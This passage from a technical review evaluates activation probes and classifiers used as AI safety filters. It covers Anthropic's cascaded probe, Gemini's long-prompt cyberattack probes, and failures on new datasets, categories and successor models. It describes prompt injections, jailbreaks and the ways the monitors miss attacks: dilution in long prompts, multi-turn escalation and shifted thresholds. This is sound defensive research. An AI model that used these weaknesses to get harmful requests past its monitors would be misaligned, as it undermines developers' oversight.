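4. The system combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and decides from the result whether to refuse.

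Training such a probe is awkward because each exchange has only one label, while the probe has to output a prediction at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one later turns to weapons. An ordinary loss would penalise the probe for calling the opening harmless in one exchange and for calling it harmful in the other, so the probe would learn to give the opening a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

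Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by changing how much each position counts. They average the raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z̄ₜ at position t. The loss at that position then gets the weight

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores (they used τ = 1). Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 positions in its innocent opening, each scoring −4, and 20 positions in its harmful part, each scoring +4. With equal weights the opening would make up 83% of the total. With these weights it makes up about 0.2%, so the probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on any position with a high score, so training concentrates on false alarms.

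Both changes improved the probe, and using them together worked best. On about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract weapons information, the probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. The all-layer probe nearly matched the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and beat another classifier about a third that size. For this comparison, the researchers set each threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, which is a problem for biologists and chemists.

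The probe also combined better with the Haiku classifier than the smaller language model did. Its scores on the test exchanges correlated less with Haiku's than the smaller model's did, and averaging the probe's scores with Haiku's gave a lower attack success rate than either detector alone. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit on a different topic, so it probably doesn't depend on the details of Anthropic's data.

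In December 2025, Anthropic ran the complete system as a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is 55,000 for the larger classifier and 500 flags. The paper compares this system with three others:

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
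| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe's advantage is that it used about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and about one-eighth as much as two classifiers in sequence. It led to slightly more refusals than either.

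In the shadow deployment, the system flagged one exchange in 2,000, so no more than one in 2,000 was a false alarm. Nobody labelled the unflagged traffic, so the number of harmful exchanges the system missed is unknown. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both report that determined people still sometimes get harmful requests past systems that include probes.

If Anthropic edited the constitution, the probe would keep applying the old definition until someone retrained it.

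### Long prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, with attack requests placed before, after or between large amounts of harmless code. The long ordinary prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. This problem was unrelated to the definition of a violation.

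Dilution explains most of this, since a 500-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes less than 0.06% of the mean. Attention pooling should do better because it can give suspicious tokens more weight, but a long enough prompt dilutes them too. Suppose the probe gives each of 100 suspicious tokens 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Those 100 tokens make up 99% of the weighted average in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 10% in a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks.

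Using the maximum token score instead makes false alarms from stray tokens more likely as prompts get longer. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. Kramár and colleagues tested a design called MultiMax, which adds up the highest token scores from several attention heads. One version missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts.

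Their preferred probe is a compromise between the two. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average, so a long prompt no longer dilutes a run of suspicious tokens.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted error over all tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
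| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax, one version | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the linear probe that uses a mean can miss nearly every long attack and still have a lower weighted error than the one that uses a moving average. An operator more worried about missed attacks would rank the detectors differently.

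Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe without any change to its design, but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the training chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The best one, trained only on short prompts, had a weighted error of 2.53%, about the same as the hand-designed probes.

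In Kramár and colleagues' results table, the best probe trained only on short prompts had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. These figures don't support their statement that one of their probes outperformed all the language models they tested. They fit better with a claim made elsewhere in the paper, which is roughly that the probe is comparable to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

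The average also hides the rolling-window probe's weakness on conversations that become malicious over several turns. The probe missed 26% of these attacks and Flash missed 14%, although both missed 8.6% of short attacks. Fixing the length problem didn't remove this weakness, even though the training data included such conversations.

Combining the probe with Flash worked well again. The probe decides when its score is very low or very high, and Flash decides the cases in between. One combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap for most settings. Google has since put probes for cyberattack requests into Gemini, but the paper gives no error rates from live use.

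The test set also included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The rolling-window probe flagged only 6.7% of the short ones, which is what Google wants under its current definition. If a company using the same probe banned discussion of real security breaches, and its users' questions resembled these, the probe would miss about 93% of the newly banned requests at the same threshold because it had learned the old definition well.

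## Tests on text from a new source

A random split puts texts from the same datasets into both the training and the test data. Datasets differ in length, formatting and topic, so a probe can score well by detecting which dataset a text came from. Mosscap, for example, is a collection of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and researchers can present every attempt after the same instruction to keep the password secret. A probe that detected this instruction would label the whole collection correctly without learning anything about attempts to extract passwords.

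In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect with a leave-one-dataset-out test, training on all datasets but one and testing on the one left out. The benchmark's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), password extraction, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails or other data that a model processes).

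Fomin had 17 datasets after merging a small one into Mosscap. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a prompt's label can usually be predicted from its dataset. Given the sizes and shares that Fomin lists, a classifier that scored each prompt only by its dataset's share of malicious prompts would be right about 90% of the time and have an AUROC of about 0.97. A probe could come close to this, since a linear classifier trained to identify the dataset from the activations was right 89.1% of the time.

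### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's main probe is a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, read at the end of the user's message. In five-fold cross-validation on the pooled data, its AUROC was 0.996. On the datasets' official test splits it was 0.997. When Fomin left each dataset out in turn, it fell to 0.912. Three other models showed the same pattern:

| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUROC |
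| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply nearly 17. All four models look equally good in cross-validation, so no one could have told from those results that the Qwen probes do much worse on new sources.

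AUROC can't be calculated for a dataset with only one class, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets. The pooled figure compares malicious prompts from one dataset with benign prompts from another, scored by differently trained probes. It therefore penalises a probe for giving a whole dataset unusually high or low scores, as well as for ranking prompts badly within it. One-class datasets don't explain the whole gap, which averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes.

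Detection rates also varied widely around the average from one dataset to another. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench and only 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. Reading a slightly later token raised the HarmBench figure to 65% but cut detection on a dataset of email injections from 71% to 29%. On InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 99% of attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

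Some of these failures may reflect a change in what "malicious" means. One InjecAgent prompt contains an instruction to email the user's search history to a named person. The user could legitimately request this, and it is an attack only because the instruction arrived inside a tool's output. A probe trained on datasets of openly harmful requests has little basis for flagging it. Leaving a dataset out of training therefore tests the probe on both new text and a somewhat different rule.

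### Shortcuts and attempts to remove them

To find out what the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Fomin trained a probe on these features and compared each feature's weight wⱼ with its weight when dataset i was left out:

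rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A value near 1 means that the weight doesn't depend on any single dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if rⱼ was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. On Llama, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama fired considerably more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so they would have passed as useful in a simple check. One kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out a single dataset. But setting all 14 to zero changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

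Seven attempted fixes changed the overall leave-one-dataset-out result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. They included reweighting the datasets, balancing the classes, zeroing the shortcut features on Gemma, and training against an adversary that predicted the dataset. In the fix that performed worst, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Detection of email injections rose by 21 points, but detection of InjecAgent attacks fell by 34. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that help to detect attacks, so removing them also removes some of the signal for attacks.

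More complex classifiers and larger models didn't help much either. A small neural network on the same Llama activations had a pooled AUROC of 0.841, well below the linear probe's 0.912. Linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B classified about 83% of held-out prompts correctly, compared with 82% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Comparison with guard models

A probe that loses accuracy on new sources can still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with two guard models and with the same Llama model prompted to act as a judge. In each comparison, the probe's threshold gave it the same false-positive rate as its competitor:

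| Attacks caught (competitor / probe) | Prompt Guard 2, 0.4% false positives | Llama Guard 3, 3.0% | Llama as judge, 4.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 37% / 46% | 97% / 64% | 86% / 67% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% / 20% | 29% / 56% | 60% / 63% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 37% / 21% | 27% / 60% | 7% / 65% |
| Injections in tool output | not tested | not tested | 22% / 95% |
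| Password extraction | 100% / 12% | 15% / 54% | 32% / 63% |

Llama Guard is far better at recognising harmful requests, which its developers trained it to do. The probe does better on injections partly because they counted as violations in its training data. Fomin also matched the false-positive rates using the benign datasets in the test, but an operator would have to choose a threshold before seeing the new text.

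The judge caught between 11% and 93% of injections, depending on which of four versions of its instructions it was given. The version that caught 93% also flagged 19% of benign prompts. At a false-positive rate of about 3.5%, the best usable version caught 46% of injections and the probe caught 68%. Of two smaller text classifiers built specifically for prompt injection, one caught only 8% of injections in emails, code, tables and tool output, and the other flagged 82% of benign prompts.

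### Alarming words and familiar phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a far larger drop in performance than Fomin did. They trained each probe on the last token's activations at the last layer, using at most 500 prompts each from one benign and one malicious dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and one of two malicious datasets, and tested them on three datasets not used in training.

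The reported losses were 15 to 99 points. Accuracy fell by at least 56 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, and one probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged only 0.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% of AdvBench. The losses on Dolly, another set of benign instructions, were 4 to 21 points.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns, and ran several tests to check. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the original pairs of datasets. A classifier could therefore do well on the ordinary test using vocabulary alone, although this doesn't show that the probes did so.

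In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent but kept the grammar, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes flagged at most 17%, so the phrasing had caused most of the false alarms. Trigger words mattered too. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe half of XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

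If the malicious training prompts shared a style that the benign ones lacked, style predicted the label as well as harm did, so training did little to make the probes detect harm rather than style. The same language models, when asked directly, classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench correctly, so they could recognise the harm. Wang and colleagues didn't report how the models did on the cleaned prompts, which would have been a fairer comparison.

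XSTest also contains harmful questions built around the same alarming words, so a probe trained on it cannot rely on those words alone. Tsatsos trained probes on its 450 prompts and tested them on groups of prompt types left out of training. The strongest text-only baseline used sequences of three to five characters. Tsatsos then trained on all of XSTest and tested on OR-Bench, which contains 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but passed the benchmark's moderation as safe.

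| Detector | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Safe but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

The probes beat the baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench, so they use some information beyond the words, but how much depends on the test set. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so their false alarms mainly affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

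*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses a stricter test that pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Difference-of-means probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an AUROC of at least 0.996 when separating AdvBench from safe XSTest prompts, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the 70 main pairs. With thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts, the probes wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of safe XSTest prompts but 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs.

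Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers trained on the same data had the opposite problem. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Text-only baselines fell almost to chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57.

The activations did contain enough information to separate the pairs. Classifiers trained on other matched pairs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98. Schwarz also fitted a covariance-corrected difference of means to about 3,000 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories, and it reached 0.945 to 0.974 without training on any of these pairs. The corrected probe also differed in layer, pooling and prompt format, so more varied training may account for only part of the improvement.

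### Why a threshold fails when the ranking holds

Suppose text from a new source shifts every activation by the same vector δ. Every score then changes by w·δ. This doesn't change the order of the texts or the AUROC within the new source, but it does change the share of texts that exceed the old threshold.

For example, let the scores of permitted texts and violations follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1. AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of permitted texts. If a new source shifts all the scores, AUROC remains 0.98 in every row below:

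| Shift in every score | Permitted texts flagged | Violations caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.8 | 20% | 98% |
| 0 | 5% | 91% |
| −0.8 | 0.7% | 71% |
| −3 | almost none | 5% |

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found errors of about this size. They trained linear probes on a mixture of benign and malicious datasets, then set the threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly. The probes flagged 12% to 20% of real users' benign prompts in ToxicChat and 15% to 26% in WildChat. Dolly also supplied some of the benign training prompts, so the probes had learned to give such text low scores, and the threshold was too low for text from other sources.

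Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead fixed the false alarms, but average detection across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. At a target of 1% false positives, average detection was only 19–42%, even though the average AUROC was 0.88–0.95. On one model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.885 for one kind of jailbreak but detected no examples of it at the threshold for 5% false positives.

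Sadhu and colleagues tested transfer between 20 domains. AUROC was at least 0.79 for every pair of domains, and a threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain typically gave about 7% in another. But in one of every 20 cases, the rate was 26% or higher. A threshold can also miss more harmful text in a new source. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

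### How serious the loss is

The results of Wang and colleagues look incompatible with the milder losses in the other studies. Part of the disagreement comes from the variety of the training data. Both Wang and colleagues and Fomin tested last-layer probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same two harmful datasets and the probes' default thresholds:

| Training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught |
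| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues: Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15% | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues: Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 42% | 29% |
| Fomin: every dataset except the one tested | 91% | 43% |

The two studies used different classifiers and may have formatted the prompts differently, but variety is the most obvious explanation for the improvement. Fomin's probe also benefited from training on HarmBench when AdvBench was left out, and vice versa. It did much worse on these requests when both were left out.

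Accuracy on a dataset of only malicious prompts is the share caught at one threshold, so it can fall to zero even when the probe still ranks most malicious prompts above most benign ones. The worst probe of Wang and colleagues caught 0.4% of AdvBench and flagged 5.4% of Dolly, which is compatible with any AUROC from nearly 0 to about 0.95. There is some evidence that narrowly trained probes can rank well. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) fitted directions on 100 prompts per class in 12 models and tested them on combinations of three harmful and two benign datasets. The lowest AUROC on an unfamiliar combination was 0.941.

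That result depends on easy comparisons between harmful requests and mostly unrelated harmless ones. Tsatsos's probes had an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998 at separating OR-Bench's toxic prompts from Alpaca instructions, but only 0.669 to 0.840 at separating the same toxic prompts from safe prompts that sounded harmful.

The collapse that Wang and colleagues found could therefore realistically happen to a probe with narrow training and an unchecked threshold, but it is a poor estimate of what probes can do in general. The loss of 8 to 17 points that Fomin found is a better starting estimate for a probe trained on many sources. An operator whose users often discuss dangerous subjects for legitimate reasons should expect a larger loss.

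### Reusing a probe on a successor model

The activations also change when a developer replaces the language model. Tsatsos took probes trained on four base models, which had learned only to predict text, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on output from its stronger model R1.

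AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. A new probe trained on the reasoning model had an AUROC only 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the old one on XSTest. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports a similar result for Gemma 3, where a direction from the base model had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model.

This happened even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. If both classes form round clouds, a rotation by θ multiplies the distance between their average scores by cos θ. At 30° the probe keeps 87% of the separation, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. On the reasoning models the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than cos θ would give, perhaps because some of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights and so didn't affect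 its scores.

This kind of reuse depends on the successor starting from the base model's weights. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to store the same information in the same coordinates, and their activations may even differ in length.

The threshold was again less reliable than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's safe prompts that sound alarming on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

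## Tests on new categories and new intents

Unlike a new source of text, a new category changes the rule. When the forum bans sales of prescription drugs, post D (leftover painkillers) becomes a violation, even if people have posted offers like it for years. The moderators then need to know whether their old probe already catches these offers and, if it doesn't, how many labelled examples they need to add the category.

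### Leaving out a whole kind of attack

Besides leaving out one dataset at a time, Fomin left out whole categories. The table compares the two tests for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (two datasets) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
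| Injections in emails, code, tables and tool output (three datasets) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts (five datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

When trained without AdvBench or HarmBench, the two datasets of harmful requests, the probe missed more than half of the requests in them. Fomin's explanation is that prompts from the two datasets have similar activations, so training on one helps the probe detect the other. The subject matter wasn't entirely new, because the training data still included jailbreaks that asked for dangerous things, such as how to make botulinum toxin. The training data mainly lacked harmful requests that were phrased plainly.

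The small drops for jailbreaks and injections may understate how much the probe depends on seeing such attacks in training. Four datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts aren't in any of these categories, and Fomin mentions jailbreaks, role-play and attempts to override instructions when describing them. If those datasets stayed in the training data, the probe was still trained on jailbreaks when the jailbreak category was left out.

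The categories also aren't very uniform. Leaving all three injection datasets out of training raised detection on one of them, a set of email attacks, by 9.9 points compared with leaving out that dataset alone. Detection rates differ by 23 to 48 points between datasets in the same category, while the averages for the three attack categories differ by only 9 points. A new attack's category is therefore a poor guide to whether the probe will detect it.

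### The Internal Compliance Score

Sadhu and colleagues tested transfer between more varied kinds of rule. Their Internal Compliance Score is a difference-of-means probe that checks text against regulations and platform policies. Fitting its direction takes as few as ten labelled pairs. The direction points from violating texts to compliant ones, so a higher score means the text looks more compliant.

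The main dataset, OmniCompliance, has cases from 20 domains, including European data protection law, American health privacy law and Reddit's content policy. Each case combines a rule with a scenario. The original cases also stated the outcome, such as a fine for privacy violations, so Sadhu and colleagues removed that field. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, mean AUROC was 0.952 with a direction from the same domain and 0.943 with a direction from another domain, so in this test directions worked almost as well on a new category.

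But the 20 domains share one dataset and one format. In a harder test, Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction on ten pooled datasets and tested it on an eleventh. Three of the eleven come from TRIDENT, a benchmark based on professional codes in finance, law and medicine, and seven are collections of harmful and harmless text. The bag-of-words model is a baseline that uses only the word frequencies of the text.

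| Dataset tested | Probe, dataset unseen | Bag of words, dataset unseen | Probe fitted on the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniCompliance | 0.783 | 0.523 | 0.976 |
| TRIDENT, finance | 0.737 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| TRIDENT, law | 0.549 | 0.865 | 0.777 |
| TRIDENT, medicine | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.916 |
| ToxicChat | 0.706 | 0.674 | 0.846 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.708 | 0.725 | 0.898 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 0.639 | 0.685 | 0.833 |
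| Aegis 2.0 | 0.694 | 0.661 | 0.780 |
| WildGuard | 0.718 | 0.623 | 0.864 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.800 |
| BeaverTails | 0.820 | 0.703 | 0.810 |
| Mean | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.849 |

The probe and the bag of words have exactly the same mean score, partly by coincidence. The probe does better on five datasets and worse on six, and its largest win (OmniCompliance) and largest loss (TRIDENT law) are both well over 0.2. Still, an operator choosing between them for a new dataset would have no reason to expect the probe to do better. Larger models raised the probe's mean only slightly, to 0.761 with 3 billion parameters and 0.758 with 8 billion.

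The chance-level AUROC in this test is also above 0.5, because Sadhu and colleagues chose the best layer using labelled texts. A random direction put through the same selection had a mean AUROC of 0.557.

### When related datasets are missing too

When one dataset was left out of the pool, closely related datasets usually remained in it. Sadhu and colleagues therefore split the eleven datasets into a compliance family (OmniCompliance and TRIDENT) and a safety family (the other seven), and withheld one family at a time. A direction fitted only on compliance data had a mean AUROC of 0.55 on safety data, and one fitted only on safety data had a mean AUROC of 0.48 on compliance data.

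The 0.48 combines very different results. On OmniCompliance the safety direction still reached 0.784, about the same as in the easier test. On TRIDENT's finance and law questions it scored 0.294 and 0.314, so it usually ranked violations as more compliant than permitted texts. Reversing the sign would turn 0.294 into 0.706, but people would need labelled examples from the new category to know to do this.

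The results for single datasets suggest that these families are a poor guide to which data are alike. Directions from the seven safety datasets had an average AUROC of 0.74 on OmniCompliance, while directions from the three TRIDENT datasets, which are grouped in the same family as OmniCompliance, averaged 0.59. The OmniCompliance direction scored 0.40 to 0.60 on the TRIDENT datasets. Sadhu and colleagues' advice to "calibrate on the family you will monitor" is sensible, but an operator has to test which datasets belong together.

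Thresholds transferred less well than rankings even among OmniCompliance's 20 domains. With a threshold meant to catch 95% of violations, the probe wrongly flagged 27.7% of compliant cases within a domain and an average of 34.7% when transferring between domains. For the worst 5% of domain pairs, it wrongly flagged at least 77% to 94%, depending on which pairs the calculation included. The paper's main text gives that range without the average, so readers could easily mistake it for a typical result.

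### A new category or a general sense of wrongdoing

A probe can catch violations in a new category because it has learned to recognize something relevant to that category, such as an offer to sell something, or because it reacts to any text that sounds like wrongdoing. Either kind of probe might work for a ban on selling painkillers. The two give different results when the rules permit something that sounds bad or ban something that sounds innocent.

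Baselines run by Sadhu and colleagues suggest that a general reaction explains much of the transfer between OmniCompliance's domains. Their probe had a mean AUROC of 0.952 on the 20 domains. A direction that separates positive from negative film reviews reached 0.914, and one associated with a model's refusals reached 0.863, though neither was fitted on any compliance labels. Before the experiments, Sadhu and colleagues set a target for the probe to beat the best simple baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 domains, and it did so in 11.

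The probe does use some information beyond words, sentiment, length and entropy. After the researchers removed what they could predict from those four features, AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.587 for random directions put through the same procedure.

Tests on datasets outside the pool showed that a direction's training labels can be a poor description of what it detects. One dataset contains terms of service that may be unfair to consumers, which sounds like a compliance topic. The direction fitted on compliance data scored 0.515 on it, close to chance, while the direction fitted on safety data scored 0.688. The compliance direction was also at chance at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.486 to 0.502 on three datasets), but it scored 0.997 on a dataset at separating responses that comply with a harmful request from refusals.

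### Do harm categories share a direction?

If probes mostly detect general wrongdoing, probes for different categories should point in similar directions. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, tested this with 55 categories of harm, from racial hate to employment scams. They trained one probe per category on Llama-3.1-8B, using ten harmful prompts from that category and ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Mean accuracy on held-out data was 0.90.

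They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of a set of vectors. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 weight vectors. To see how similar this makes the probes, write each weight vector as a shared part c plus a part δₖ of its own:

wₖ = c + δₖ

If the vectors have equal length and the individual parts are perpendicular to c and to each other, the cosine similarity between any two probes is about 0.95.

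The design favours this result because every probe contrasts prompts from the same harmful dataset with Alpaca, so c includes any difference in style between the two sources as well as any general representation of harm. Shah and colleagues also found that shifting the model's activations along this shared direction cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. This suggests that the direction is related to harm, though a strong push in an unrelated direction might also disrupt a jailbreak.

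Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still accurate, which they take as a sign that each category needs more than one direction. But a trained probe's weights usually aren't parallel to the difference between the two class averages, so removing the probe's direction can leave some of that difference in place, and the new probe may use it. The new probes also resembled one another, with one direction accounting for at least 84% of their squared length in every layer.

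Sadhu and colleagues found a similar pattern among their 20 domain directions. They computed the participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of independent directions in a set of vectors. The ratio would be 1 if all 20 directions were parallel and about 18 if they were random. It was 1.5 on the 1-billion-parameter model and 3.2 to 3.5 on two 8-billion-parameter models.

However, two very different directions can also rank texts similarly. On the smallest model, the cosine between the compliance direction and the refusal direction was only 0.15, although both separate OmniCompliance's cases well. The geometry shows at most that categories from one dataset, compared with one kind of harmless text, share a dominant direction. The TRIDENT results suggest that the same direction might not work for a rule about conflicts of interest at a bank.

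### Tests that separate the two explanations

A probe that detects only wrongdoing in general can pass an ordinary category holdout, so a more informative test has to require more than that.

Schwarz's matched pairs compare violations with harmless texts that are equally alarming and on the same subject. Probes that had looked nearly perfect on easier comparisons did much worse on these pairs. Sadhu and colleagues' probe flagged 44% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound alarming but are permitted. It also flagged 18% of ordinary instructions, so alarming words don't explain all its false alarms.

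Another test uses violations of one category as the permitted examples for another. If a forum bans data theft but allows talk of weapons, a probe for data theft should score posts about stolen databases above posts about rifles. In the simple model above, with difference-of-means probes, the average score of a probe's own category exceeds that of harmless text by |c|² + |δₖ|², which we can set to 1. The average score of another harmful category exceeds that of harmless text by |c|², or 0.95. The gap between the two harmful categories is therefore a twentieth of the gap between the probe's own category and harmless text, so a probe that does very well on the usual test could be close to useless on this one.

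The words that trigger Shah and colleagues' probes support the same conclusion. Shah and colleagues ranked words in a collection of toxic prompts by each probe's score. The weapons probe and the data-theft probe read different layers, but their ten highest-scoring words include nine in common, among them "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The other two words, "terrorism" and "hardware", each appear on only one list.

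A holdout test should also include detectors that have no information about the new category, such as the film-review direction. If one of them does nearly as well as the probe, the result is weak evidence that the probe has learned anything about that category. The most direct test keeps the text the same and changes the rule, because a probe that detects only general wrongdoing will give the same score under both rules.

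### How many labels a new category needs

Where transfer fails, the moderators have to label examples, and theory suggests that they might need many. In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, a study of sorting user requests by type, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) analyse how fast the estimate of a class's average activation improves with more labelled examples. The error is roughly proportional to √(d/N), where d is the number of values in each activation and N is the number of labelled examples, so doubling d doubles the number of examples needed for the same error.

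For a difference-of-means probe, suppose that activations vary equally and independently in every dimension with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true class averages are D apart. With n labelled pairs, the fitted direction has a cosine of about

D / √(D² + 2d/n)

with the best direction. For D = 5 and d = 2,048, the best direction would separate the classes almost perfectly. The table compares the AUROC that this calculation gives for the fitted direction with what Sadhu and colleagues measured on OmniCompliance using activations of the same size.

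| Labelled pairs | Calculated AUROC | Measured AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.939 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.947 |

Probes do much better at these sizes than the calculation predicts, probably because real activations vary mostly in a small number of dimensions. The choice of pairs mattered little. Over 50 random draws of ten pairs, the standard deviation of AUROC within a domain averaged 0.014. Logistic regression matched or slightly outperformed the difference of means at every size from 2 to 200 pairs.

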